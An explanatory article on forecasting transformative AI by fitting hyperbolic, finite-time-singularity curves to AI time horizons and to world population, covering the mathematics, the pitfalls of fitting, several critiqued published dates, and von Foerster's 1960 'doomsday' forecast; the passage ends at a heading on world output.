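# Forecasting transformative AI from hyperbolic trends, and why the forecasts agree on a date

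## What is a hyperbolic forecast of transformative AI?

A hyperbolic forecast of transformative AI is a prediction of when artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the world. The forecaster fits a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date to a record of past growth, such as world population or the performance of AI systems, and uses that date as a guide to when the transformation will come. The forecaster has to believe only that growth has been speeding up in a regular way that cannot last past a certain point, not that population or AI performance will become infinite. Fits of this kind go back to 1960, when the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

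The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, which uses it for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser says most people who meet this definition underestimate how large a change it describes, partly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed far more after the first industrial revolution than in response to the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

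Transformative AI is defined by its effects on society, whereas terms such as "artificial general intelligence" refer to what a system can do, as LessWrong's *Transformative AI* points out. This makes it hard to measure, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says it is far from obvious what it would mean for an advance in AI to bring about change on that scale. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined AI as transformative if it drives world output to grow by 20–30% a year, which is roughly ten times the current rate and would double output every three or four years.

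### Four kinds of growth

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past data and reading future values off its continuation. The choice of curve matters a great deal.

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so its doubling time (the time the quantity takes to double) stays constant, and the quantity remains finite at every date. In superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. Many different curves fit that description, and the pseudonymous physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, criticizes forecasters who use "superexponential" as though it meant one specific curve. Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth of the form C/(t* − t)^β, where t is time and C and β are positive constants. As t approaches t*, the denominator shrinks to zero and the quantity grows past every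 finite level, so t* is called the singularity date.

The table shows four quantities that all start at 1 and initially grow at 10% a year. The double exponential, an exponential whose exponent grows exponentially, is an example of superexponential growth that does not reach infinity at a finite date.

| Curve | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 9.9 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 1.99 | 3.00 |
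| Exponential | 1.22 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 7.39 |
| Double exponential | 1.25 | 1.91 | 4.30 | 5.43 | 595 |
| Hyperbolic (t* = year 10) | 1.25 | 2.00 | 10.0 | 100 | no value |

The two accelerating curves stay within 5% of each other for the first five years, but only one goes to infinity, in year 10. Someone with noisy data from those five years could show that growth was speeding up, but would have trouble showing that a singularity date existed.

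### The equation and its solution

One equation produces three of the four curves. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes it as the form economists typically use:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the growing quantity, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, and k is a constant. The exponent r sets how strongly A feeds back into its own growth. With r = 0 there is no feedback and growth is linear. With r = 1 the speed is proportional to A, so growth is exponential. With r above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, so growth is hyperbolic and A goes to infinity at a finite date, the singularity.

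The equation for double exponential growth has A log(A) on the right-hand side instead, which rises faster than A but more slowly than A raised to any power above 1. A forecaster who uses kA^r therefore assumes that superexponential growth must end in a singularity. Ord argues that superexponential growth without a singularity becomes the normal case once a model allows for the time each round of feedback takes.

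The case r = 2 is the easiest to solve.

1. Start from dA/dt = kA².
2. Move everything involving A to one side: dA/A² = k dt.
3. Integrate from time 0, when the quantity is A₀, to time t: 1/A₀ − 1/A = kt.
4. Rearrange: 1/A = 1/A₀ − kt.

The quantity 1/A therefore falls in a straight line, and it hits zero when t = 1/(kA₀). At that moment A is infinite, so this is t*. Writing kt* in place of 1/A₀ gives 1/A = k(t* − t), and turning both sides over gives

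A = C/(t* − t), with C = 1/k.

*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (Korotayev and Malkov, 2012) uses this curve for world population. The growth rate at any moment is kA, which equals 1/(t* − t), so the time left until t* is 1 divided by the current growth rate. That is ten years for a quantity growing at 10% a year and fifty years for one growing at 2%.

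For other values of r above 1, the solution is C/(t* − t)^β with β = 1/(r − 1). *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) gives an equivalent form. The time left until the singularity is 1/[(r − 1) × growth rate]. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) works through an example for AI software, with an exponent of 1.39 and an initial growth rate of 15.4% a month, equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. The curve reaches infinity after about 17 months, a figure the paper presents as an illustration, not a forecast. The result depends heavily on the exponent. With the same starting growth, an exponent of 1.1 would give 65 months, and the time increases without limit as r falls towards 1.

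### Doublings that keep getting shorter

AI forecasters often skip the differential equation and describe the acceleration directly. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, a model of when AI will outperform the best human programmers, include a scenario in which "each successive doubling takes 10% less time". Suppose that the next doubling takes a time D and that each later one is shorter than the one before by a fraction s. All the doublings together then take

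D + D(1 − s) + D(1 − s)² + …

Call this total S. The terms after the first are the same series multiplied by (1 − s), so S = D + (1 − s)S. Solving for S gives D/s, so infinitely many doublings take a finite time.

If D = 6 months and s = 10%, the doublings last 6 months, then 5.4, then 4.86, and so on, for a total of 6/0.1 = 60 months. The first ten take 39 months and multiply the quantity by about a thousand. The next ten take 14 months and bring it to about a million times the starting level, and the ten after that take less than 5 months. The infinitely many remaining doublings fit into the final two and a half months. If the doubling time had stayed at six months, the quantity would have grown a thousandfold by month 60 and would keep doubling every six months after that.

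As titotal notes, the starting level doesn't appear in the formula. Neither does the level the forecaster cares about. The singularity date depends only on D and s, and s is a small number that is hard to estimate. Cutting it from 10% to 5% moves the date from five years away to ten. The curve is the same hyperbola as before, written differently. Shrinking each doubling time by 10% corresponds to an exponent r of about 1.15, while r = 2 means that each doubling takes half as long as the last.

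### Why growth might feed on itself

Ordinary reproduction gives r = 1, because twice as many people have twice as many children. r = 2 requires a second source of feedback, which is usually taken to be ideas. Korotayev and Malkov explain this feedback with a model by the economist Michael Kremer, in which technology limits how many people the world can feed. If population rises from 10 million to 100 million, technology must have improved about tenfold to support them. There are also ten times as many potential inventors, so technology now improves at ten times its former percentage rate. Because the level of technology and its percentage growth rate are both ten times higher, its absolute growth is a hundred times higher, as A² requires.

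Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, gives a version for the whole economy that anyone can check by hand. The economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output a year. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to every input. Doubling the labour, capital and skills would double output by itself, and the doubled technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. In the next generation, each input gains 4 units, going from 2 to 6, and output reaches 36. One more round takes it to 1,764. If technology were frozen, output would instead rise to 2, 4 and then 8, which is exponential growth. Technology makes the difference because one person can use an idea without making it less available to everyone else.

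Coefficient Giving describes a loop in which more ideas lead to more people, who produce more ideas, and a possible new loop in which AI systems could take the place of people. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) models this switch. While humans design AI systems, the speed of progress depends on human intelligence, which stays fixed, multiplied by the current level of AI, A, and growth is exponential. Once AI does the designing, A replaces human intelligence in the equation, and the rate of progress becomes kA², where k is a constant.

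None of this guarantees that r stays above 1. New ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and if this happens fast enough, adding researchers will not make up for it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, takes the possibility of hyperbolic growth from self-improving AI seriously but calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. The feedback argument gives a reason to try fitting a hyperbola, but the value of r has to come from data.

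### Three dates that are easy to confuse

The singularity date is when the fitted curve reaches infinity, and is not in itself an event. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects the modelled quantity to reach infinity, and Johansen and Sornette treat singularities as idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Growth may well slow long before t*. Genewein and colleagues expect friction to bend the curve into an S shape in any finite system, although nobody knows where the bend would begin for AI.

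Some measures, however, could reach infinity without much happening. Ord's example is the average time a system runs between mistakes. If that becomes infinite, the system has only become perfectly reliable at one kind of task. Much the same applies to an AI system's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An AI with an infinite time horizon on a set of routine computer tasks might still learn slowly or lack originality.

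Another date is when the curve crosses a threshold, a level that the forecaster equates with transformative AI or some other milestone. On a hyperbola, this date always comes before t*. In the six-month example above, the curve reaches a thousand times its starting level in month 39 and a million times in month 53, while the singularity date is month 60 whichever threshold is used. Choosing the threshold is a matter of judgement. Working from the same measurements, Lifland put the time horizon needed for a superhuman programmer at 10 years, 80 times Jurkovic's figure of a month and a half.

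Kendiukhov distinguishes a "weak" singularity, when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a "strong" one, when machine intelligence becomes infinite. In his illustrative example, the weak singularity arrives after about ten years and the strong one after about twelve. Many writers call either one "the singularity", and Genewein and colleagues observe that the word is now common even for growth that has no mathematical singularity.

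The last date is when society changes, which is the date the definition of transformative AI refers to. It may come well after AI crosses a capability threshold. Roodman points out that people take time to adopt innovations, a delay that the smooth equations leave out, and Muehlhauser allows that AI's effects could be more or less locked in before they are realised. There may also be no single date, since Genewein and colleagues think a series of transformative changes could describe the transition better than one large step. A forecast of t* = 2030 for some measure of AI is therefore compatible with a threshold crossed in 2028 and an economic change the size of the industrial revolution in 2045, or with no such change.

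Distinguishing the dates matters for the method's best-known claim, that all hyperbolic projections of future growth converge around 2030. Turchin (2021) concludes this in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* after comparing several projections that he regards as independent, including von Foerster's population curve and extrapolations from lists of turning points in history.

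## How is a singularity date fitted to data?

To fit a hyperbola, a forecaster finds the values of C, β and t* that bring the curve C/(t* − t)^β closest to a set of measurements. If β is fixed at 1, the forecaster can do this by hand, by drawing a straight line through the reciprocals of the measurements and reading off t* where the line reaches zero.

Suppose an index stood at 5 in 2010, 6.67 in 2015, 10 in 2020 and 20 in 2025. The reciprocals are 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. They fall by 0.05 every five years, so they reach zero in 2030, and the fitted curve is 100/(2030 − t).

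These invented numbers lie exactly on a hyperbola, but real measurements scatter around any curve. The forecaster then has to make several decisions, each of which can move the date by years: which series to use, how to measure the gap between the data and the curve, how to handle β, how far ahead to search for t*, and which other curves to try.

### Choosing the series

A single set of test results can yield two series with different trends. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes their time horizons. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the same test results to compute the longest task on which an AI system is more reliable than METR's human testers. METR's standard time horizons slightly favoured an exponential, while the human-relative measure strongly favoured a hyperbola that reached infinity on 2 September 2026.

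That date depended on the humans' success rate. METR's fitted curve predicts that they would succeed at 22% of 16-hour tasks, but METR thinks they had too little incentive to finish the long ones. If better-motivated people succeeded 50% of the time, the date would move to 28 December 2026, or to 16 April 2027 if they succeeded 80% of the time.

Before the post appeared, METR published results for a new model, Claude Opus 4.5. Its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. Against the hypothetical humans with a 50% success rate, its horizon was 36 minutes. The horizon is the point where the AI's reliability curve crosses the human one, and the two curves had become almost parallel, so a small change in either moved the crossing point very far. The nearly infinite horizon showed little more than that the model had caught up with METR's testers.

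The fitted date also depends on which years of data are used. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) finds that world population grew hyperbolically only from about 1700, and gets a singularity date of 2030, compared with von Foerster's 2026.

### Choosing the scale

A computer fit usually minimises the squared distances between the curve and the points, and the result depends on the scale used to measure them. On the ordinary scale, a 10% miss is 2 at a value of 20 but 0.5 at an earlier value of 5, so the later miss counts 16 times as much after squaring. On a logarithmic scale, equal percentage misses count equally. The ruler method's reciprocal scale gives more weight to early misses, because small early values have large reciprocals.

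The table shows how t* changes in the example when one measurement is wrong by a factor of two and β is fixed at 1.

| Change to the data | t* on the ordinary scale | t* on the reciprocal scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2030.0 | 2030.0 |
| 2010 value halved | 2029.2 | 2025.5 |
| 2010 value doubled | 2032.4 | 2042.5 |
| 2025 value halved | 2043.5 | 2037.1 |
| 2025 value doubled | 2026.8 | 2027.8 |

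On the ordinary scale, an error in the last point can move the date across a range of 17 years, compared with only three for the first point. Errors of this size are realistic. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the confidence intervals on time horizons often extend a factor of two in both directions, because only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours. An error that doubled every value would change C but not t*. But METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the uncertainty is greatest for the newest and most capable systems, which supply the last points.

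The end of a series also matters so much because hyperbolas with different singularity dates look alike far from those dates and separate as they get close. Geologists can test this on rock, because its cracking under pressure often speeds up hyperbolically until it breaks. *Forecasting Multiphase Magma Failure at the Laboratory Scale Using Acoustic Emission Data* (2018) describes experiments that crushed samples of porous glass and volcanic rock, recorded the sounds of cracking and tried to forecast the moment of failure from part of the record. For the most porous samples, the forecasts became much worse when more than the last fifth of the record was missing for glass, or more than the last tenth for volcanic rock. Losing the beginning of the record did less harm. Someone forecasting AI cannot know what fraction of the full record they have.

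The ruler method keeps the last points from dominating the fit, but it can give the wrong date. Volcanologists have long used it to forecast eruptions from accelerating ground movement and earthquakes. In *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena* (2011), Bell, Naylor and colleagues tested it on 200 simulated sequences in which failure always came on day 1,000. In every simulation, the forecasts made throughout the last third of the sequence were too early. Taking reciprocals distorts the random errors, and a least-squares line doesn't account for the distortion. On records from before the 1989 eruption of Mount Etna, the method routinely gave dates that had already passed when the forecast was made. Bell and colleagues got better results by fitting the curve to the untransformed measurements, with an error distribution suited to the data.

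### Why the exponent and the date trade off

So far β has been 1. Fitting the example with β = 2 uses the square roots of the reciprocals, which are 0.447, 0.387, 0.316 and 0.224. They no longer lie exactly on a line, but the best line through them reaches zero in about 2041. The resulting curve passes within 8% of all four points. With β = 3, the date moves to mid-2051.

The growth rate of a hyperbola at time t is β/(t* − t). A short series measures this rate better than it measures β or the singularity date t*. In the example, the rate averages about 9% a year, which a hyperbola can match with a small β and a near t* or with a large β and a distant t*. Each extra unit of β therefore pushes t* back by roughly 1 divided by the growth rate, or about 11 years here.

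A forecaster can distinguish these curves only by how their growth rates change. On a hyperbola, 1 divided by the growth rate shrinks by one year every year if β is 1 and by half a year every year if β is 2. Measuring this requires accurate growth rates at both ends of the series, and each growth rate is already a difference between two noisy measurements. Waiting helps more, because by 2028 the curve with β = 1 reaches 50 and the curve with β = 2 reaches only 28.

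When Johansen and Sornette fitted long records of population, output and share prices directly, the fits were "highly degenerate", meaning that many combinations of date and exponent fitted almost equally well. They then fixed the date, t*, plotted the logarithm of the data against the logarithm of t* − t, and read the exponent off the slope. This gives a unique exponent for each date, but someone still has to choose the date. When they let the date and exponent both vary for population, they got 2078 and an exponent of about 1.9, half a century after von Foerster's date.

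A forecaster can fix β from theory, for example by taking β = 1 from a model of population and technology. The date t* is then no more reliable than the theory. Otherwise the forecaster has to estimate β and t* together, and uncertainty in one carries over to the other.

### Searching for the date and comparing curves

The search for t* goes through a list of candidate dates, finds the best C and β for each, and records how far the resulting curve is from the data. For the four example points, with distance measured on the logarithmic scale, it gives the following results.

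| Curve | Best β | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, t* = 2027 | 0.6 | 5% |
| Hyperbola, t* = 2030 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Hyperbola, t* = 2035 | 1.5 | 3% |
| Hyperbola, t* = 2040 | 2.0 | 5% |
| Hyperbola, t* = 2050 | 2.9 | 7% |
| Exponential | none | 10% |
| Straight line | none | 19% |

The bottom two rows are the comparison that any hyperbolic forecast needs, because a hyperbola may fit well and still fit no better than a curve without a singularity date. The comparison is fair only if every fit uses the same data, scale and measure of error.

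A hyperbola with β free has three adjustable constants, one more than an exponential, and can imitate an exponential as closely as anyone likes. If β and t* increase together, the growth rate β/(t* − t) hardly changes over the period of the data. Comparing closeness of fit alone therefore can't favour the exponential. Statisticians correct for this with criteria that penalise each extra constant, such as the Akaike information criterion. Using that criterion, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* gave the exponential a weight of 0.55 and the hyperbola 0.45 on METR's standard measure, but 0.01 and 0.99 on the human-relative measure. The post warns that both results depend heavily on which AI models are included, and it left out the two oldest.

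In laboratory data, too, the hyperbola tends to become the better fit only late in the record. Vasseur, Wadsworth and colleagues (2015), in *Heterogeneity*, compared exponential and hyperbolic fits to the cracking of porous glass. The early cracking generally followed an exponential, and the hyperbola was strongly preferred only when the whole record was used, especially for the most porous samples. For the least porous samples, the forecast error could exceed the length of the experiment.

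Even if a hyperbola fits the data better than an exponential, a double exponential may fit just as well. *Finite-time singularity in the evolution of hyperinflation episodes* (2008) reports that the hyperbola and the double exponential are essentially indistinguishable until the time left before the singularity is about as short as the gap between measurements. With data every five years, they can be told apart only in roughly the last five years. The comparison should also include curves that level off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time-horizon data and found that its steepest point had already passed. They present the fit to show how fragile such forecasts are, and time horizons have kept rising since.

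### Reporting an interval

A single date hides all of this, so a careful forecaster reports a range, like the one in the table above. The range includes every date whose curve fits the data almost as well as the best curve, refitting β for each date. Statisticians call this a profile likelihood. Filimonov, Demos and Sornette (2016) refined the method in *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast* to date the end of financial bubbles, and they describe earlier estimates of that date as quite unstable. If several separate dates remain, they treat each as a scenario and compare how well the data support it.

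If the four example measurements had independent errors of about 5%, the usual 95% rule would accept dates from about 2027 to 2039. This interval extends three years before the best-fit date and nine years after it, because a larger β is enough to fit a later date, while an earlier date soon gets too close to the last data point. With errors of 11%, the test does not rule out even an exponential, which never reaches a singularity, so the interval has no upper end.

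Something similar happens with real time horizons. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis from 2026, fitted four shapes of curve that described the past equally well but gave different forecasts. It also tried a curve with a singularity date. A Bayesian fit starts with a prior, here the range of dates the analyst considers plausible, and uses the data to narrow it. The range hardly changed, so the data held almost no information about the date. A forecaster replying to Hilton in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* acknowledges that their own model includes a superexponential option mainly for conceptual reasons, and that current data do little to distinguish it from an exponential.

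### Hyperbolic fits to AI time horizons

Valentin2026's LessWrong post *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* shows several of these problems. It fits hyperbolas with different exponents to METR's time horizons through GPT-5 and finds that even with an exponent of 1, the mean squared error is a third of the exponential's.

| Exponent β | Singularity date | Time from a one-month horizon to the singularity | On 5 December 2026 |
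|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | 1 day | passed |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 1 month | passed |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 4 months | passed |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 7 months | ahead |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 12 months | ahead |

Time horizons were still finite after each of the three dates that have passed. The author had never equated these dates with a technological singularity.

Another LessWrong user, gjm, read the code and found that the comparison was unfair because the program had fitted the hyperbolas to the time horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms. Fitting to logarithms gives small and large values equal weight, so the exponential missed the large recent values by more, and those misses dominate an error measured on the ordinary scale. When gjm fitted the exponential to the time horizons themselves, its total error was 0.107, against 0.141 for the hyperbola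 with exponent 2. The exponential also did better when gjm fitted both curves to logarithms. Valentin2026 checked, agreed, and added a note at the top of the post saying that the theoretical motivation still stood but had no experimental confirmation so far.

The original results already gave reason to doubt the fitted dates, because the error kept falling as the exponent β rose, all the way to 40. A hyperbola with an exponent of 40 and a distant singularity date is nearly an exponential over a few years of data, so the search was heading towards a curve with no singularity. Beyond the first step, each extra unit of β moved the date by about 6.4 months. This nearly matches the exponential that gjm fitted, which grew at a continuous rate of 1.84 a year, since 1 divided by 1.84 years is 6.5 months. In effect, the data determined only a growth rate, and the date then depended on the choice of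 exponent.

Valentin2026 stopped at an exponent of 3, partly because critical exponents in physics are usually close to 1 and partly because the author believed the singularity should follow within a few months of the time horizon reaching one month. The post credited this threshold to Nikola Jurkovic, who replied that it wasn't what he had meant. An exponent of 3 gave a date two days after von Foerster's 13 November 2026, which the author called a funny coincidence. Exponents of 2 and 4 would have missed von Foerster's date by six months in opposite directions.

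### A singularity on a Tuesday

Cam Pedersen's half-joking post *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (February 2026) fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress, dated the singularity to 18 July 2034, and included a countdown to the millisecond. The measures were scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge; the amount of text a model processes per dollar; the time between releases of leading models; the share of code written by the programming assistant Copilot; and the number of AI papers about "emergent" behaviour over the previous 12 months.

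For four of the five, the fit had no best date. Moving t* further into the future always improved it or, for Copilot, made no difference. Pedersen's curve was k/(t* − t) + c, where the constant c lets the whole curve slide up or down. Counting time from the start of the data, its first part expands to

k/(t* − t) = k/t* + kt/t*² + kt²/t*³ + …

The first term is a constant, which c can cancel. The second is a straight line, and the third bends it upwards. The third term is t/t* times the second, so a later t* means less bend, and a larger k can keep the slope the same. As t* goes to infinity, with k increasing to hold the slope fixed, the hyperbola becomes a straight line.

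If the data are straight, or bend downwards as test scores do near their maximum, the best t* is therefore infinitely far away. A computer can only try a finite list of dates, so it returns the last one. For example, suppose the values for 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2025 are 5, 10, 15 and 20. A curve with a singularity in 2030 accounts for 86% of the variation in these numbers, one with a singularity in 2050 for 98.1%, and one with a singularity in 2100 for 99.7%. A search that ends in 2050 returns 2050 and a search that ends in 2100 returns 2100, though the series has no singularity date.

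Pedersen let a series count only if its fit peaked at some finite date and then got worse. Only the number of papers passed this test. When Pedersen removed it, the date jumped to the edge of the search grid, while removing any other series changed nothing. Copilot had only two data points, which a curve with two free constants can fit exactly for any date. After a reader found mistakes in three of the MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond. Pedersen interpreted the results to mean that human excitement about AI was going to infinity while the machines improved at a steady pace.

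The test doesn't support even that conclusion. A peak shows that a series bends upwards, but an exponential does too. For example, if the values for the same four years were 5, 10, 20 and 40, which is an exponential series, Pedersen's curve would fit best with a singularity in about 2034, accounting for 99.97% of the variation. (The match with Pedersen's own year is a coincidence.) Pedersen had dismissed exponentials at the outset because they never reach infinity at a finite date, and so never tested the paper count against an exponential, the most important alternative.

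The scales also differed, as they had for Valentin2026. Pedersen took the logarithm of text per dollar because one very cheap model would otherwise have dominated the fit. An exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so this measure had to grow faster than exponentially to show a peak, while the paper count, left on the ordinary scale, only had to grow faster than linearly.

### Checks for any fitted date

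A reader with the data and a spreadsheet can test most published singularity dates in an afternoon.

1. Refit with β set to 1, 2 and 3. If the dates are spaced by about 1 divided by the growth rate, the fit has measured a growth rate and little else.
2. Extend the search by 50 years. A date that moves with the edge of the grid is not a result.
3. Fit an exponential and a straight line to the same points on the same scale, and penalise the hyperbola for its extra constant. If it still wins, try a double exponential.
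4. Halve and double the last value, then leave out the last two points.
5. If the date comes from several series, remove them one at a time.
6. Look for an interval that lets β vary, and see whether it has an upper end.
7. Cut the data off several years early and fit again. If the earlier fit gives a date that has already passed, or one far from the published date, the published date may move just as far when new data arrive.

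## What dates did population and economic growth give, and what happened?

The best-known hyperbolic forecast comes from *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The actual population that day was a little over 8 billion. Later fits to population and to world output gave dates from 2005 to 2078. The reason population stopped following the curve matters more for AI than the missed date, because some writers think AI could restart the process that produced the curve.

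### The forecast of 1960

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for the same food, so their numbers level off. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, suggested that people might be different because they can communicate and form coalitions. A fully connected population is in effect one player in a game against nature. If larger coalitions play that game better, the growth rate should rise with population.

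They tentatively wrote the growth rate as a₀N^(1/k), where N is population and a₀ and k are constants. This is the earlier equation dA/dt = kA^r in different notation, with r equal to 1 + 1/k for their k, so the solution is a hyperbola with exponent β = k. They called its singularity date "doomsday".

To test the idea they collected 24 published estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ almost to 1958, and threw out any that seemed to have been copied from one another. A least-squares fit gave

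N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The stated uncertainty was ±5.5 years for the date and ±0.009 for the exponent, and the curve typically missed the population estimates by 7%. An exponent this close to 1 means that the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the number of people, and that each doubling takes about half the time left before the forecast date. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out that on this curve population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

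The exact day was a joke. The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the science doesn't support such precision, since the error range in von Foerster's paper runs from 2021 to 2032. The paper makes another joke by running the curve backwards to a population of one, which puts "Adam" 200 billion years ago, long before any astronomer's date for the start of the universe.

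Because population had stayed close to the curve through several technological revolutions, von Foerster and colleagues seriously argued that technology had always kept the food supply in step with population and would do so for at least three more generations. Their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. One year before doomsday, the formula gives about 180 billion people, or 3,400 per square mile of land. They therefore proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social control on fertility that would work like a thermostat. In 1960 this meant roughly halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family.

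The forecast was also conditional from the start. According to its subtitle, population will approach infinity if it grows as it has for two millennia. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster clearly did not expect this to happen and was making a point about how populations come to regulate themselves.

### Kremer's explanation

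Coalitions could explain why growth sped up, but not why the exponent was near 1. Kremer's 1993 paper, *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave a reason for the exponent with a model of population and technology. Johansen and Sornette set out the model in three equations, where L is population, A is technology and Y is output.

1. People have more children whenever there is food to spare, so output per person stays at subsistence level: Y/L = constant.
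2. Output depends on technology and labour but with diminishing returns, because the amount of land is fixed: Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1.
3. Every person has the same chance of a useful idea, and new ideas build on old ones: dA/dt = BLA, where B is a constant.

The first two equations fix how many people a given level of technology can feed. Population is proportional to A raised to the power (1 − α)/α. If α is one third, for example, doubling technology lets the same land feed four times as many people. Population therefore grows (1 − α)/α times as fast as technology in percentage terms. The third equation puts technology's growth rate at BL, so

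dL/dt = [(1 − α)/α] × B × L²

Here r = 2, so the solution is a hyperbola with an exponent of exactly 1, close to the 0.99 that von Foerster and colleagues had measured.

Kremer checked the result against population estimates going back to one million BC and found that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population. The model also implies that regions with more people should have progressed faster than smaller ones they were cut off from. This matches the order in which Eurasia-Africa, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania developed. The comparison covers only four regions, which differed in many ways besides population, but it doesn't depend on guesses about how fast the ancient world grew.

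The first equation is the weakest for modern times because it requires people to turn every gain in output into children. As Roodman notes in the summary of the 2020 study for Open Philanthropy, women in most of the world have had fewer children over the last century or so while living standards have risen. When people have fewer children as they get richer, population stops following technology and the L² equation fails, even if new ideas keep coming at the same rate per person.

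### How population left the curve

The table compares the populations predicted by the 1960 formula with the actual ones. The actual figures up to 1999 come from Johansen and Sornette, and the 2023 figure is the World Bank's, as used by Yakovenko. The last is the United Nations estimate, as reported in Sputnik's *联合国粮农组织：2015年以来全球人口增长8亿* (2026).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
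| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For three decades, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* in *Science*. His *Papers on World Population* lists it among several follow-ups.

The growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1% a year, in 1968 according to Roodman and in 1970 according to Johansen and Sornette. By 2020 it had fallen by half. The 1960 curve predicted growth of 2.1% around 1980, 5% by the end of 2006 and 13% by 2019. Total population was already 7% above the curve in 1960 and for some years grew faster than the curve did. It therefore stayed above the curve until the early 1990s, and the slowdown became visible in the totals about 25 years late.

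The United Nations now expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026). Families have become smaller, as the 1960 paper recommended, but mostly without the "peoplo-stat" it proposed for controlling population.

### How loosely population fixes the date

The paper's uncertainty of 5.5 years was too small even for a curve fitted to past data. Johansen and Sornette fitted population data up to the late 1990s with the date set at 2030, 2040 and 2050. The fits gave exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, and Yakovenko considers all three consistent with 1, given the scatter in the data. If so, the data are compatible with dates at least twenty years apart.

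Yakovenko's own date has moved too. The abstract of a July 2024 talk, *The Mathematics of Population Growth* (Yakovenko, 2024), used data up to 2022 and kept von Foerster's date of 2026. The article published the following year used data up to 2023 and gave 2030. One more year of data adds little information about three centuries of growth, so the four-year shift suggests that the date was never precise.

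*End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the 1960 model, suggests trying a doomsday of 2100 with an exponent of 1.17, which it says also gives a reasonably nice fit. The fit is judged by eye and is worse than it looks. On that curve, population would have grown by about 0.9% a year between 1960 and 1974, but it actually grew by about 2%. The data count against 2100 only if the forecaster checks growth rates as well as totals.

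Cutting off the data early moves the date much further. The slower curve that Yakovenko fits to the years before 1700 reaches infinity in the year 3130. A forecaster who used the same data and method in 1700 would have been wrong by eleven centuries, because growth sped up sharply soon afterwards, a change Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. This conflicts with the claim by von Foerster and colleagues that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the evidence of the time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

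Yakovenko doesn't expect the population to become infinite in 2030 either. The article modifies the hyperbola so that population peaks at 8.23 billion on the singularity date and then falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. This forecast can be tested soon, because the UN's count has been rising by about 80 million a year and should pass 8.23 billion almost at once, although the World Bank series that Yakovenko uses runs slightly lower. The modified curve also fits past growth poorly. Its growth rate peaks in 1998 at about 1.6% a year, whereas actual growth peaked at 2.1% some thirty years earlier.

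### Fits to world output

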